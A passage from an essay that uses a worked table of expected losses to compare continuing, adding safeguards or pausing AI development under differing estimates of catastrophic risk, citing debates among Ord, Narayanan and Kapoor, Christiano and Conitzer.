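| Risk if nothing changes | Carry on | Safeguards | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.5 | 60 |
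| 2% | 20 | 15 | 62 |
| 10% | 100 | 55 | 70 |
| 25% | 250 | 130 | 85 |
| 50% | 500 | 255 | 110 |

Minimising expected loss means choosing the option with the lowest figure in the row for one's best estimate. If the probabilities and losses are right, no other rule does better on average. Ord and colleagues add that the rule is a reasonable minimum even for cautious people, who would count a risk as at least as bad as its expected loss. But the choice depends heavily on which row is used. For the divided panel, the mean of 25% favours a pause, while the geometric mean of about 2% favours safeguards.

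Narayanan and Kapoor object that if someone values all the people who might ever live, extinction becomes so bad that even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other concern. *Big Bang, Low Bar* accepts that this is a problem for tiny probabilities but replies that the claimed risks from AI are far from tiny.

If 50% is the highest estimate anyone can defend, guarding against the worst plausible case means using the bottom row and choosing a pause. The best argument for this is that a catastrophe is irreversible, so nobody can learn from it or make up the loss later. In the example, pausing when the risk is 0.1% loses 59 units more than carrying on, whereas carrying on when the risk is 50% loses 390 more than pausing. But the rule needs a defensible limit on what counts as plausible, and a pause can also go badly. It might not reduce the risk at all if it allowed a less careful developer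 to take the lead.

The third approach is to choose a policy that does acceptably under many priors. Safeguards are the best of the three options for any risk between 1% and about 14%, so people whose estimates are 2% and 10% can agree on them without settling their dispute. If the safeguards also prevented 6 units of ordinary losses, such as theft, they would be better than carrying on even if the risk were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of policy. But someone who puts the risk at 50% would lose 145 units by choosing safeguards instead of a pause, so the approach works only if one can first rule out the highest estimates.

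Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He reasons that if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. Better security is valuable under almost any estimate of takeover risk, but the pause is harder to justify to someone whose estimate is 0.1%.

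No single developer controls the total risk. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers whether to let AI systems start designing their successors when another party faces the same choice, and argues that there aren't yet clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes. Suppose the risk is 20% if two companies go ahead, 18% if only one does and zero if neither does. A company that expects its rival to go ahead can cut the risk by only 2 percentage points by holding back, so both could go ahead even if they agree on every probability. An agreement to hold back would remove all 20 points.
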